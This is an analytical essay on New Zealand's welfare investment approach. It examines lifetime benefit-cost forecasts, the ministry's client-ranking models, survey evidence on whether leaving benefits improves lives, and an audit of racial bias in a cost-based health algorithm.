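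The shares are the hardest part to estimate, because people leave benefits, return to them and move from one to another. In the ministry publication *Benefit System Report 2025*, Harrow and Walton (2025) note that people tend to move over time from benefits where they are expected to look for work to benefits where less is expected of them. A forecast for a jobseeker therefore has to include the chance that the person will be on a disability benefit in ten years.

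These movements also create an accounting problem. Suppose actuaries forecast that a jobseeker will draw $40,000 in unemployment payments and later $100,000 in disability payments. Greenfield pointed out that they could divide the forecast between the two benefits, or assign all $140,000 to the benefit the person receives now. The national total is the same either way, but jobseekers look much more expensive under the second method. That would give managers who move resources towards expensive groups more reason to help jobseekers.

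Discounting converts a future payment into its value today. A dollar due in 20 years is worth less than a dollar now because the government could invest today's dollar. At a rate of 5%, $10,000 due in 20 years is worth $3,769. Lowering the rate to 3% raises that value by 47%, to $5,537, even though nothing has changed in anyone's life.

The discount rate can also change who ranks first. For example, one person might cost $100,000 in five years and another $150,000 in 15 years. At 5%, the first person has the higher forecast, $78,000 against $72,000. At 3%, the second does, $96,000 against $86,000. An official who chooses the rate for sound financial reasons may not notice that it also affects people's place in the queue.

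Greenfield advised the government to publish a central estimate, one as likely to be too low as too high, and thought that estimating its uncertainty would be an unnecessary complication. Accident insurers estimate this uncertainty because they need enough money in reserve to pay claims. The New Zealand government did not plan to build such a reserve for welfare, so the advice made sense for the accounts. It makes less sense once managers have to answer for changes in the total, because they need to know whether a change is larger than the estimate's uncertainty.

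### Three valuations

The first total was $78.1 billion at the end of June 2011. Greenfield put annual spending on these benefits and services at about $10 billion, so the total equalled nearly eight years of spending. *Measuring early results and learning from them*, a review by New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, gives the next two totals as $86.8 billion in June 2012 and $76.5 billion in June 2013.

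The total rose by $8.7 billion in 2012 because changes to the discount rate and higher inflation added $13.4 billion. Without them, it would have fallen by $4.7 billion, so the rise was almost useless as a measure of how well the ministry was helping people. The actuaries reported these effects separately because the ministry could not control them. They also found that predicted costs had dropped by $3 billion, mainly because there were fewer clients than they had expected, and thought that earlier welfare reforms had probably helped.

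The 2013 total is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It was $7.4 billion below the ministry's forecast of $83.9 billion, but only $1.8 billion of the difference, about a quarter, came from having fewer clients than expected. The actuaries thought new work requirements and the pilots of a new case management service had "probably contributed" to this part, but did not say how much.

The breakdown suggests that fewer people than expected were on benefits in both 2012 and 2013, which a simple count would also have shown. It does not support the impression the headline figure gives, that the ministry did terribly in 2012 and very well in 2013.

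### The weekly match

*Client Service Matching*, an undated guide from the Ministry of Social Development, describes a weekly procedure for allocating case managers' time. The procedure had three stages: a set of rules, two predictive models and a capacity filter. All clients could ask for general case management, and the procedure determined who would also get a more active service, in which staff contacted the client first. It did not affect clients' access to financial support.

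The ministry offered four active services. Work Search Support ran seminars for people who probably had the skills to find a job. Work-focused case management gave jobseekers individual help, and a separate version served people with a health condition or disability. The most intensive, Integrated Services, was for clients the ministry believed needed a lot of one-to-one support before they could start work.

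The rules first determined which services a person could have, based on facts such as age, time on a benefit, work obligations, health, and the status of any children in care. Someone the ministry had excused from looking for work might not need an intensive service. The models then ranked people within each service.

For most services, the ministry used the Service Effectiveness Model. It compared each client with past clients to predict whether that person would do better with an intensive service than with a less intensive one. Its inputs included:

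- age and gender;
- time on the current benefit, and how long ago any earlier benefit ended and why;
- the amount of supplementary payments;
- the number of days since the last Special Needs Grant, a one-off payment for an essential cost.

This target is a treatment effect, the kind of quantity needed to solve the planner's problem. But the ministry defined a better outcome as greater independence and less need for support, which is closer to fiscal saving than to wellbeing.

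The model had too little information about Integrated Services clients to predict reliably who would benefit, so the ministry used the Liability Estimator Tool instead. The tool forecast a person's lifetime benefit cost from their type of benefit, age, number of children, age of the youngest child, reason for the latest claim, past spells on benefits, spells due to illness or disability, and number of hardship payments.

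A heading in the ministry's guide presents this score as a prediction of who will benefit from the service, while the text below calls it a proxy for how much people need the service. It forecasts neither, since a young parent could score highly mainly because of their age.

A reasonable defence of the tool is that the rules had already narrowed the pool to people who seemed to need intensive help, and the ministry had to order them somehow. Someone likely to receive benefits for many years also gives a successful service more time to have an effect. But ranking by cost makes it harder to fix the shortage of data that led to it. If people with low forecasts rarely get the service, the ministry learns little about whether it would have helped them. Giving some places by lottery would have produced that information.

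Finally, the capacity filter compared each ranking with the number of places at each service centre. A centre with 40 places and 60 high-priority clients would serve the top 40 and move the other 20 to the next most intensive service with room. Two people with identical scores could get different help because they lived in different towns.

Case managers could recommend moving a client to another service based on their conversations with the client. But neither staff nor clients could see the scores, so a client who thought the ranking was wrong would not have known what to dispute.

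It is unclear whether the ministry still uses either model. In August 2025, the Ministry of Social Development (2025) told someone who had asked about its algorithms that it used them in many business processes, but declined to list them because that would take too much work. It had asked the person to narrow the question and had received no answer.

### What the accuracy scores measure

The ministry checked its models with a "gains" statistic, which is 0 when a model puts people in random order and 1 when the order is perfect. The Liability Estimator Tool scored 0.86. The Service Effectiveness Model's submodels, one for each service, scored between 0.64 and 0.83.

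A score of 0.86 means that the tool ranked clients in an order fairly close to that of the outcomes the ministry tested it against, not that it was right 86% of the time. The guide does not specify those outcomes, but they cannot have been complete lifetime costs for young clients, because a 25-year-old's benefit payments up to age 65 will not be known for another 40 years.

The models predict different things, and cost is probably easier to predict. People who have spent long periods on benefits tend to do so again, and age alone determines how many years are left before 65. The cost model's higher score therefore doesn't show that it was the better guide to whom to help.

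The statistic also describes the whole ranking, while the ministry's decision depends on the order of people near the cut-off. A model can be excellent at separating clients with very high costs from those with very low costs, but poor at ordering the candidates for the last ten places. The ministry could only have found out whether the right people were getting those places by measuring what the service did for them.

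### From jobseekers to sole parents

The forecast had its largest documented effect on how the ministry divided resources between groups. In a 2014 passage quoted by Rosenberg, ministry staff who led the work wrote that spending had moved away from short-term jobseekers, whose forecast costs were low, and towards groups with higher forecast costs, such as sole parents. People on the former unemployment benefit had the lowest average forecast cost of any main benefit group.

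The ministry made the change because of early trial results as well as forecast cost. The Office of the Auditor-General reports that the ministry added 18,000 sole parents to work-focused case management after the trials suggested that the service shortened their time on benefits. A high forecast cost and some evidence of a saving together make a much stronger case for putting a group first than a high forecast alone, at least for an agency that wants to save money.

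Jobseekers may have been worse off as a result. A 2015 ministry report, which Rosenberg also quotes, suggested that the focus on sole parents might partly explain why the rate at which jobseekers left benefits had been fairly stable for three years. In earlier years, more of those resources would have gone to jobseekers. The ministry knew much less about what jobseekers may have lost than about what sole parents gained. The Office of the Auditor-General notes that the ministry's analysis of its trials did not examine whether the intensive services disadvantaged other clients.

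Small effects could decide which group was the better investment. In the year to June 2014, the ministry spent $126 million on work-focused case management for just over 84,000 people, or about $1,500 each. Harrow and Walton put the average forecast for people on main benefits in 2014/15 at $150,000. The service would therefore have paid for itself if it lowered an average person's forecast by about 1%.

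### From dollars to years

The ministry now gives more prominence to a different estimate, the number of further years people will spend on a main benefit before they turn 65. It comes from the Social Outcomes Model, which uses linked records from many government agencies to project how people aged 16 and over will move into, through and out of the benefit system. The model can also project outcomes in employment, health, justice and education.

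The figures published in 2025, based on data up to September 2024, vary widely by group.

| Group | People | Average future years on a main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on a main benefit | 419,000 | 14.3 |
| Jobseeker Support, work ready | 129,000 | 13.8 |
| Jobseeker Support, health condition or disability | 95,500 | 13.3 |
| Supported Living Payment | 112,000 | 13.0 |
| Sole Parent Support | 79,400 | 17.5 |
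| Under 25 on Jobseeker Support | 46,800 | 20.0 |
| Youth Payment or Young Parent Payment | 3,100 | 25.0 |

The Supported Living Payment is for people whose ability to work is permanently and severely restricted, and for those who look after someone needing full-time care. Its recipients average slightly fewer future years on a benefit than jobseekers who are ready to work, probably because they are older and have fewer years left to count. Future years on a benefit are therefore a poor measure of how badly off someone is now, and an agency that ranked people by them would strongly favour the young.

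Politicians have quoted the figure of 20.0 years for young jobseekers, which is easy to misread. In November 2025, in reply to a question about a National Party claim, the Ministry of Social Development (2025) explained that the figure counts only future years on a benefit and excludes any on the state pension. The ministry's estimate for people under 25 who are not on Jobseeker Support, whether they are on another benefit or none, is 6.2 years. The two groups differed in many ways before anyone claimed, so the gap of almost 14 years does not measure the effect of claiming Jobseeker Support.

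Counting years solves one serious problem with counting dollars. Between the 2023/24 and 2024/25 models, the average forecast cost of a person on a main benefit fell from $271,000 to $262,000, while the average number of future years on a benefit rose from 13.4 to 14.3. Harrow and Walton attribute the lower cost to the government's decision to raise benefits in line with inflation from April 2024 onward. An agency with a dollar target would have recorded an improvement, even though the ministry expected people to spend longer on benefits and receive less.

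The same thing had happened on a larger scale between 2021/22 and 2022/23, when the average cost fell by a fifth, from $349,000 to $278,000, while the average number of years rose from 12.8 to 13.6. Inflation and changes to how benefits rise each year affected the dollar figures throughout this period. They don't affect a count of years, which also needs no discount rate.

But counting years on a benefit can miss progress that forecast cost captures. New Zealanders can receive Jobseeker Support while they work, as long as they earn less than a set amount. If someone takes a part-time job and their payment shrinks, the forecast cost falls, but they may still spend the same number of years on a benefit. That progress may matter a great deal to the person.

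The economy also affects both measures. Harrow and Walton give three reasons for the latest rise they cover in future years on a benefit: more people were returning to benefits after leaving, economic forecasts were worse, and fewer people who received Jobseeker Support because of a health condition or disability were leaving it. The average has since risen again. News Wire's *New Zealand beneficiaries now expected to stay on welfare for 15 more* (2026) reports that the ministry estimated 15 years for the year to June 2026, although it had aimed for a decrease and the government had introduced tougher rules for jobseekers.

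In April 2026 someone asked the ministry for its advice to ministers on the move from actuarial reporting to wellbeing or social outcomes. The Ministry of Social Development (2026) replied in June that it tries to make its work reflect the priorities of the government of the day. It said it had not discontinued its benefit reports, though their content and presentation had changed. It refused most of the request because the documents were not held in one place, but released two papers, one from November 2017 on modelling social outcomes and one from October 2025 on the findings of the latest benefit report. It also cited two recent publications as examples of its reporting on long-term benefit liability. The ministry still publishes the dollar forecast, so the change is one of emphasis.

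### Sole parents in the 2026 budget

The government still presents help for sole parents as an investment that will pay for itself. The New Zealand Government's *Budget 2026 welfare package supporting information* (2026) describes a scheme to provide case managers for 25,000 sole parents from July 2026 to June 2028. The scheme also pays for wage subsidies and a flexible fund to deal with obstacles to work. It costs $93.3 million, or about $3,700 per sole parent.

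The Ministry of Social Development's factsheet *Invest in employment supports for sole parents* (2026) estimates that benefit payments will be $190.5 million lower over four years. Subtracting the cost of the scheme leaves $97.2 million, which is the figure in New Zealand Government's *Incentivising work and independence* (2026), the announcement of the package. The factsheet's text calls the $190.5 million a net saving, but its table shows that this is the amount before the cost is subtracted.

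The scheme costs $34.6 million more than it saves in its first year and roughly breaks even in its second. The net saving comes from the two years after the funding ends, when the ministry expects benefit payments to be lower by $70.7 million and then by $62.1 million. The forecast therefore depends on sole parents staying in work without the extra support.

To justify the scheme, the ministry cites the 17.5 years that sole parents can expect to spend on a benefit. It also cites an evaluation of intensive case management for sole parents between October 2012 and July 2017, which found a return of about $3.40 for every dollar spent. The first figure shows that there is a lot of future spending to reduce, but only the evaluation is evidence that case management saves money. The budget assumes a more cautious return of about $2.04 per dollar over four years.

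Even so, the evaluation covers a period that ended nine years before the new scheme began. The ministry will have to find jobs for these parents in a weak labour market. Susan St John, an economist at the University of Auckland, doubts that there are enough suitable, well-paid jobs (*Is public debt or rampant child poverty the real crisis?*, 2026).

About 81,500 people were on Sole Parent Support in March 2026, so the scheme has room for fewer than a third of them. The ministry does not explain in the factsheet how it will choose. It could start with the parents who are forecast to stay on a benefit longest, or with those whom its evaluation suggests will respond best, and these may be different people. The ministry also expects the scheme to raise family incomes and reduce child poverty, but the $97.2 million includes only the government's savings on benefits.

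## Benefit records and linked surveys: does lower cost mean better lives?

A cost forecast measures only spending, which would matter much less if lower spending on benefits reliably came with better lives. Researchers in New Zealand can test whether it does by linking people's benefit records to their tax records and their answers in national surveys.

### The official defence

The New Zealand Productivity Commission's *More effective social services* (2015) defends the use of forecast cost. The government had asked the commission, an independent public body, how social services could achieve better results. Rosenberg quotes its view that forecast cost is "strongly correlated with what society does care about", at least for employment services, where the ministry mainly used it. People who find work and keep it will probably draw less in benefits later, and employed people tend to do better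 in other ways too. On this view, a falling forecast is a sign that lives are improving, even if nobody has measured the improvement.

Rosenberg found that the commission cited little evidence for this beyond an assertion by the Welfare Working Group and a national survey in which people with jobs rated their wellbeing higher. The survey describes the average job, but people who leave benefits may only be able to get worse ones. Rosenberg argues that the defence depends on three assumptions: that most people who stop drawing benefits have found work, that the work makes them better off than the benefit did, and that work is the only gain worth weighing against cost.

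### Where people go when they leave

The ministry recorded "obtained work" as the reason for 45.6% of benefit cancellations in 2014. Some of the others who left may also have had jobs, but the ministry generally didn't know. Rosenberg calculated that even if everyone who might have found work had done so, 39.8% would still have left without a job. Tax records similarly show that 52.8% of the people who left a benefit in 2013 were employed a month later, a lower share than in any year from 2001 to 2008.

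Gibbs, Hu and Bloomer (2021), in *What happened to people who left the benefit system*, used linked government records to follow a later group for the ministry, made up of 111,027 people who left a main benefit in the year to June 2019 and stayed off it for at least a calendar month.

| Reason for leaving | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 51,426 | 46.3% |
| Other, earning under $100 a month | 17,313 | 15.6% |
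| Study or training | 10,446 | 9.4% |
| Moved overseas | 7,776 | 7.0% |
| Other, earning $100 to $1,512 a month | 5,907 | 5.3% |
| Other, earning $1,512 a month or more | 5,622 | 5.1% |
| Detention | 5,262 | 4.7% |
| New partner | 4,506 | 4.1% |
| Death | 2,637 | 2.4% |
| Reached 65 | 132 | 0.1% |

About one leaver in 14 had died or gone into detention. The circumstances of the 17,313 people with almost no earnings are less clear. Some may have had savings or a supportive family, a few probably had self-employment income, which the monthly tax data do not cover, and others may have had nothing. All of them stopped costing the benefit system money, at least for a time.

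It's also unclear how many leavers stay in work, because the answer depends heavily on how staying in work is defined. Rosenberg reports that only 15% of people who left a benefit in 2011 were in work and off benefits throughout the next two years. This is a very strict test, since a single month out of work counts as a failure. Only about half of the group had a job a month after leaving, and among them the figure is nearer 29%.

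*Successful benefit to work transitions* uses a less strict measure, the average share of time people spent employed and off benefits. Someone who worked for 23 of the 24 months would fail Rosenberg's test but score 96% on this one. The study covers only adults who moved from a benefit into work in 2001/02. They averaged 72% in the first year and 61% in the second, but more than half received some benefit income again within two years.

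The results for 2018/19 fall between these extremes. Gibbs and colleagues found that 60% of people who left benefits for employment stayed off them for the whole of the next year. But only 42% earned at least $1,512 in every month of that year, roughly the pay for 20 hours a week at the minimum wage. So at least 18% stayed off benefits even though they earned less than that in at least one month.

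Superu, then a government research agency, found an even wider gap between leaving benefits and having a job. Its *Off benefit summary* describes a sample of 140,000 people who left benefits in the year to June 2011. Two years later, according to Indian Newslink's *Just where do people go when they move off a benefit?*, 75% were not on a benefit but only about 33% were employed. The outcomes of another 18% were unknown.

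The assumption that people leave benefits for work is therefore right for about half of them at first, and for fewer as time passes. Many also return. Of the jobseekers classed as ready for work who left in the period Rosenberg examined, 40% were back on a benefit within a year. A lifetime cost forecast handles this better than a simple count of leavers because it includes the chance of returning, so departures that do not last reduce the forecast cost only slightly. But when someone leaves for good without finding a job, the forecast still counts the full saving.

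Records like these also cannot show whether a job was good, whether a person without a job had somewhere to live, or whether someone would have left the benefit without the ministry's help. The ministry generally learned how people were doing only if they applied for a benefit again.

### Whether the work improves their lives

To find out, researchers have to ask people. Rea, Anastasiadis and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring new ways to measure wellbeing*, did this with existing data. Statistics New Zealand runs a General Social Survey of about 8,500 people every two years. Some of them happen to be interviewed shortly before they move from a benefit into work, and others shortly afterwards. Because the timing is down to chance, the two groups should be alike except that one has already started work.

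Between April 2008 and April 2017, almost 200,000 people spent at least six months on a benefit and then at least six months in employment. The survey interviewed 228 of them within six months of the move, 123 before it and 105 after.

| Outcome | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income after tax, in 2014 dollars | About $2,400 | About $3,100 |
| Enough money for everyday needs | 47% | 73% |
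| Enough free time | 62% | 49% |
| Very good or excellent health | 48% | 48% |
| Enough bedrooms for the household | 88% | 88% |
| No problem with damp at home | 83% | 75% |

The gains in income and in having enough money are large and very unlikely to be due to chance, so they are good evidence for the commission's defence. The changes in free time and damp could easily be due to chance. Because the sample is small, the health result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 14, so it is not strong evidence that health was unaffected.

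The moves studied are also the ones most likely to go well. Almost 495,000 people moved from a benefit into work over those years, but only 40% of them met both six-month conditions, so the study leaves out anyone whose job ended after three months. Rea and colleagues add that cause and effect may run the other way, since someone whose health improves may then be able to take a job.

American evidence suggests that work doesn't always raise income. *Welfare, Work and Wellbeing* (Wilkinson, 2017), a report for the business-backed think tank the New Zealand Initiative, describes a federal evaluation of 11 mandatory welfare-to-work programmes. Over five years in the 1990s, the programmes raised single parents' employment and earnings and reduced their use of benefits. They generally did not raise total income or reduce poverty, presumably because families lost about as much in benefits as they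 gained in wages. Some of the most disadvantaged participants ended up poorer.

The quality of the job matters too. Rosenberg cites research on Germany's Hartz reforms, which tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits and cut payments. People spent less time on benefits, but their later earnings were 10% lower. Wilkinson cites Alicia Sudden's online survey of 234 people in New Zealand who had moved from a benefit into work. They reported being much happier than they had been on the benefit, though casual workers gained the least. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

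Wilkinson still concludes, from a larger international literature, that involuntary unemployment is very bad for people and that satisfying work is usually good for them, which seems right. But according to the same literature, people's wellbeing drops when they lose a job and does not keep falling the longer they are out of work. Wilkinson infers that a policy to improve wellbeing need not focus on the long-term unemployed, whereas a policy to reduce forecast cost would have to.

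Rosenberg gives the example of a skilled print worker who has been made redundant. The worker will find another job eventually, probably a worse-paid one, so the forecast cost is low. An agency that ranks people by cost would put the worker near the back of the queue, even though retraining could make a big difference to their pay and working life.

### What else benefits are for

Under New Zealand's Social Security Act 1964, the benefit system was meant to get people into jobs, support them while they were out of work, and help those who should not be expected to work because of illness, disability or caring responsibilities. Rosenberg describes a sole parent who has just come out of a traumatic relationship. A year at home on a benefit may be exactly what this parent and the children need, but a cost forecast counts that year only as spending.

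The Productivity Commission warned that "slavish application" of an approach that counts only the government's costs and benefits could have perverse results. Its example was early death from obesity, which would lower future spending. It recommended refining the ministry's measure to reflect wider costs and benefits.

Rosenberg makes a similar point about schools. Good early education makes children more likely to go to university, which costs the government money. A ministry trying to minimise future education costs would therefore cut early education. Nobody proposes this, because education clearly has benefits as well as costs.

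Another objection is that benefit payments are transfers, which move money from one person to another without using up labour or materials. Suppose someone with no other income loses a benefit of $20,000 a year. The government saves that amount, but the country produces no more than before, unless lower taxes encourage people to work or invest. If the person instead leaves the benefit for a job that produces $45,000 worth of goods a year, the country gains that output, minus the value of whatever the person used to do with the time, such as looking after children. The government saves the same $20,000 on benefits in both cases.

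The forecast counts the taxpayers' gain without counting the recipient's loss.

### Past policy and the job market

The benefit records behind the forecasts depend on what the ministry was doing at the time. If it had spent years helping unemployed people find jobs while mostly leaving sole parents alone, sole parents would have stayed on benefits longer, and the model would forecast a higher cost for a sole parent than for an equally employable jobseeker. Rosenberg points out that part of this difference would come from the old policy, not from sole parents themselves. The actuaries apparently tried to correct for policy changes by adjusting for the quarter each record came from, which Rosenberg considers a blunt method.

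This also makes it less clear what the forecast measures. A ranking by forecast cost is supposed to reflect what people would cost without the service. But if many similar people received help in the past, their records reflect what people cost with some help. The group the ministry used to serve best may therefore appear to cost little and lose its priority.

The job market has a larger effect on the total. Rosenberg cites ministry modelling in which unemployment falls by about two percentage points, to roughly its level before the global financial crisis. That fall would reduce total forecast cost by far more than the ministry's own services were likely to. To have a similar effect, the ministry would need to raise the rate at which jobseekers and sole parents left benefits by a further 25%. The rate for sole parents had already risen by 19% in a year, after considerable effort and stricter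 rules.

This objection applies more strongly to judging managers by the total than to ranking people by their individual forecasts, because high unemployment might raise most forecasts without changing their order much. But judging performance was a central use of the forecast. In *Forward liability and welfare reform in New Zealand*, Chapple (2013) calls the forecast "the key performance management tool" for Work and Income, the part of the ministry that deals with claimants.

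Even a fall in cost that the actuaries credit to policy can have several causes. Parliament of Australia's *Investment approach to welfare* notes that in the 2014 valuation the effect was greatest among single parents, for whom case management seemed to strengthen the effect of new obligations to look for part-time work. Some parents may have welcomed the help, while others may have left benefits because the rules had become harder to meet.

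### Replies to the critics

Bill English, then the finance minister, accepted part of this criticism in a 2015 speech that Rosenberg quotes. English said the government had used fiscal cost in welfare as a proxy for the economic and social benefits of getting people into work, but also measured wider results. He said it would use cost-benefit analysis where it could, in a way that "informs judgment, rather than replaces it". Rosenberg thought this was much closer to a real investment approach than what the ministry was doing.

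Wilkinson reports that in its formal response to the commission in 2017, the government only partly agreed to widen the measure beyond fiscal cost, which it considered generally adequate.

Wilkinson defends the lifetime forecast mostly for the incentives it creates. The ministry also had a target to cut the number of working-age clients from 295,000 to 220,000. Staff can meet such a target by concentrating on easy cases, because a person who was about to find a job counts as much as someone who would have spent 30 years on a benefit. A lifetime forecast gives much more credit for helping the second person, so Wilkinson values it as a way to keep agencies from giving up on people with the most serious problems.

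Wilkinson also thinks a wellbeing target would make agencies less accountable. Analysts can measure health, income and safety separately, but they then have to decide how much each matters, and an agency that can argue about the weights can always find some sign of success. The commission gives this worry some support, because it found that agencies had measured too little of what social programmes achieved, partly because nobody had agreed on how to measure their value.

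The argument about incentives works well against a simple headcount, but it does not show that lower cost means better lives, and Wilkinson doesn't claim that it does. The report describes the overlap between cost and wellbeing as imperfect and says that the government must keep measuring the wellbeing of people who leave benefits to keep the two goals aligned. It also concedes that New Zealand had very little evidence of this kind. In a critical foreword, the former Green MP Sue Bradford says she would scrap the cost forecasts, but she and Wilkinson agree that the government should not count people leaving benefits as a success without knowing what became of them.

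### How recipients compare with everyone else

A cost forecast might still be a rough guide to who is badly off now. In *Measuring the living standards of people receiving income-tested main benefits* (2019), Rea, Anastasiadis and colleagues linked the 2016 General Social Survey to benefit records and compared 573 people aged 18 to 64 who were receiving a main benefit with 4,800 who were not.

| Outcome | On a benefit, with children | Not on a benefit, with children | On a benefit, no children | Not on a benefit, no children | Share of all those affected who are on a benefit |
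|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material deprivation | 48% | 11% | 41% | 8% | 28% |
| Not enough money for everyday needs | 36% | 9% | 46% | 8% | 30% |
| Often put off seeing a doctor because of cost | 19% | 7% | 26% | 6% | 24% |
| Depressed in the last four weeks | 28% | 16% | 43% | 15% | 18% |
| Lonely in the last four weeks | 6% | 6% | 14% | 6% | 14% |
| Low life satisfaction | 8% | 3% | 22% | 4% | 29% |

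People on benefits were worse off on almost every measure, often by a wide margin. This supports a modest version of the cost defence, since an agency that looks among benefit recipients for people in need will find many. The comparison does not show that benefits make people unhappy or ill. Many people receive a benefit because they are too ill to work, and the comparison does not adjust for differences such as age or health.

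The table is less encouraging for an agency that has to choose between recipients. Recipients without dependent children were almost three times as likely as those with children to report low life satisfaction, and more than twice as likely to be lonely. But the ministry forecasts especially high costs for sole parents, who made up about two-thirds of the recipients with children. Ranking by cost would therefore probably move many people with children ahead of people who were less satisfied with their lives. The choice of wellbeing measure also matters, because material deprivation was slightly more common among recipients with children, although that difference could be due to chance.

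A direct test would compare recipients with high cost forecasts to recipients with low ones. Comparing recipients with everyone else cannot show whether the people at the top of a cost ranking are worse off than those in the middle.

The last column of the table shows that most people in hardship were not on a benefit. Recipients made up 28% of those in material deprivation and 29% of those with low life satisfaction. The true shares are probably somewhat different, because the survey misses some recipients. In the survey, 8% of working-age adults were on a main benefit, compared with 10% in official records. Rea and colleagues suspect that the missing recipients include some of the worst off, since the survey excludes anyone who is homeless or lives in a hostel.

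*Tracking wellbeing in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Prickett, Nguyen and Deak, 2023) makes the same kind of comparison over a longer period. It uses six rounds of the General Social Survey from 2008 to 2018, with about 8,000 people in each, and a labour force survey of about 15,000 people in 2020/21. Benefit recipients rated their health at about 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.7 for other people, and the gap barely changed. Recipients also remained lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, although the gap in life satisfaction narrowed slightly towards the end.

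Money was the exception, as the share of recipients who said they did not have enough for everyday needs fell from 44% in 2008 to 26% in 2020. The largest drop came after 2018, when the government increased help with housing costs and introduced a winter energy payment. Prickett and colleagues warn that their results do not establish causes, and both the survey and the mix of people on benefits changed over the period. But if higher payments explain even part of the improvement, lives got better because the government spent more, which would count as a setback if judged by forecast cost.

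### People who receive nothing

Some people who qualify for a benefit never get one. Chapple and Hyslop (2021), in *Hits and misses*, estimated how many by matching a June 2016 labour force survey to tax and benefit records for 19,011 people aged 18 to 64. They used each person's answers about work, health, family and income to judge whether they qualified for one of the three main benefits, then checked whether they were receiving any.

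About 40% of the people who seemed to qualify were receiving no main benefit. The figure was 43% for Jobseeker Support, 38% for Sole Parent Support and 36% for the Supported Living Payment.

Chapple and Hyslop put the number of people missing out on Jobseeker Support at 47,100, which looks too low. They calculate that this group equals 40% of everyone on any main benefit, but then take 40% of only the 117,954 people on Jobseeker Support. The survey represents 2.85 million adults, of whom 7.3% seemed to qualify, and 43% of those received nothing, so their own rates imply about 89,000 people.

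The rates are also rough. The survey has limited information about health, so it is hard to tell who qualifies because of illness or disability. Under the same method, 56% of people receiving the Supported Living Payment appeared not to qualify for it, and much of that is probably measurement error. Some apparent non-claimants may also have been about to claim. People who had left a job in the previous three months were 26 percentage points more likely to go without Jobseeker Support than eligible people who had never worked.

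Other patterns suggest a more lasting problem. Among people who qualified for Jobseeker Support, those born overseas were 14 percentage points more likely to receive nothing, though the gap was smaller for those who had lived in New Zealand longer. Men who qualified for Sole Parent Support were almost 30 percentage points less likely than women to receive it. People who stood to gain less money were also less likely to claim. Earlier research suggests that some people do not know they qualify, find the rules too complicated or feel ashamed to apply. Bradford believes that others stay away because they fear how Work and Income will treat them, but that cannot be tested with these data.

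A forecast for current recipients leaves all of these people out. Extending it to the whole population, as Australia did, would give them a score but might not raise their priority, because if people like them have rarely claimed benefits, the model will predict that they will cost little, however much they are struggling.

A cost target also gives an agency no reason to find people who aren't claiming benefits they are entitled to, because a successful campaign to tell them would raise the forecast cost. Chapple and Hyslop estimate that unclaimed benefits save the government about $950 million a year. That figure uses their low headcounts, but it also assumes that each person would have received an average payment, which is probably too much.

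## Audits and re-analyses: what happens when the target is changed

A forecast of benefit costs understates the needs of people who rarely claim. Health care spending similarly understates the needs of people who use little care. Researchers could measure this problem in one American case because they had records of how much was spent on each patient's care and how ill each patient was.

### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

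Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

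The audit covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in a given year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. A score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

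The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

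The explanation is that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Simple averages don't show this gap, because Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than white patients but had 58% more chronic conditions. Their care also involved less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

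Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. People with insurance may still live far from a clinic, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system because of how it has treated Black people in the past. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. The audit does not separate these causes, but all of them lower spending without lowering need. Even a perfect forecast of cost would therefore have understated how ill the Black patients were.

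The manufacturer had reasons for choosing cost as the target. The programme aimed partly to reduce costs, and patients with the highest future costs could plausibly have gained the most from it. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### How much the target mattered

The audit's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses each patient's actual health in the year being predicted, which nobody knows when choosing whom to enrol, and it only replaces white patients with Black ones. It measures the size of the gap, but a real algorithm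 with a better target would probably change the list much less.

To see how much less, they trained three new models on the hospital's own patients. The models used the same method but predicted different things: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

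| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, to 26.7%. It also made the algorithm worse at identifying expensive patients, as the top group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. But total cost was a doubtful target even for an insurer that only wanted to save money, because care management saves money mainly by preventing medical crises and tends to raise spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is closer to what the programme could save, and the model that predicted it directly captured more of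 it.

The 84% reduction in bias comes from a separate test, in which the manufacturer repeated the audit on its national records for about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to change the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions. The test measured the gap in illness at equal scores, not enrollment, so the result does not mean that 84% more Black patients would get help. It suggests that an agency can keep cost in its target and still remove most of the gap.

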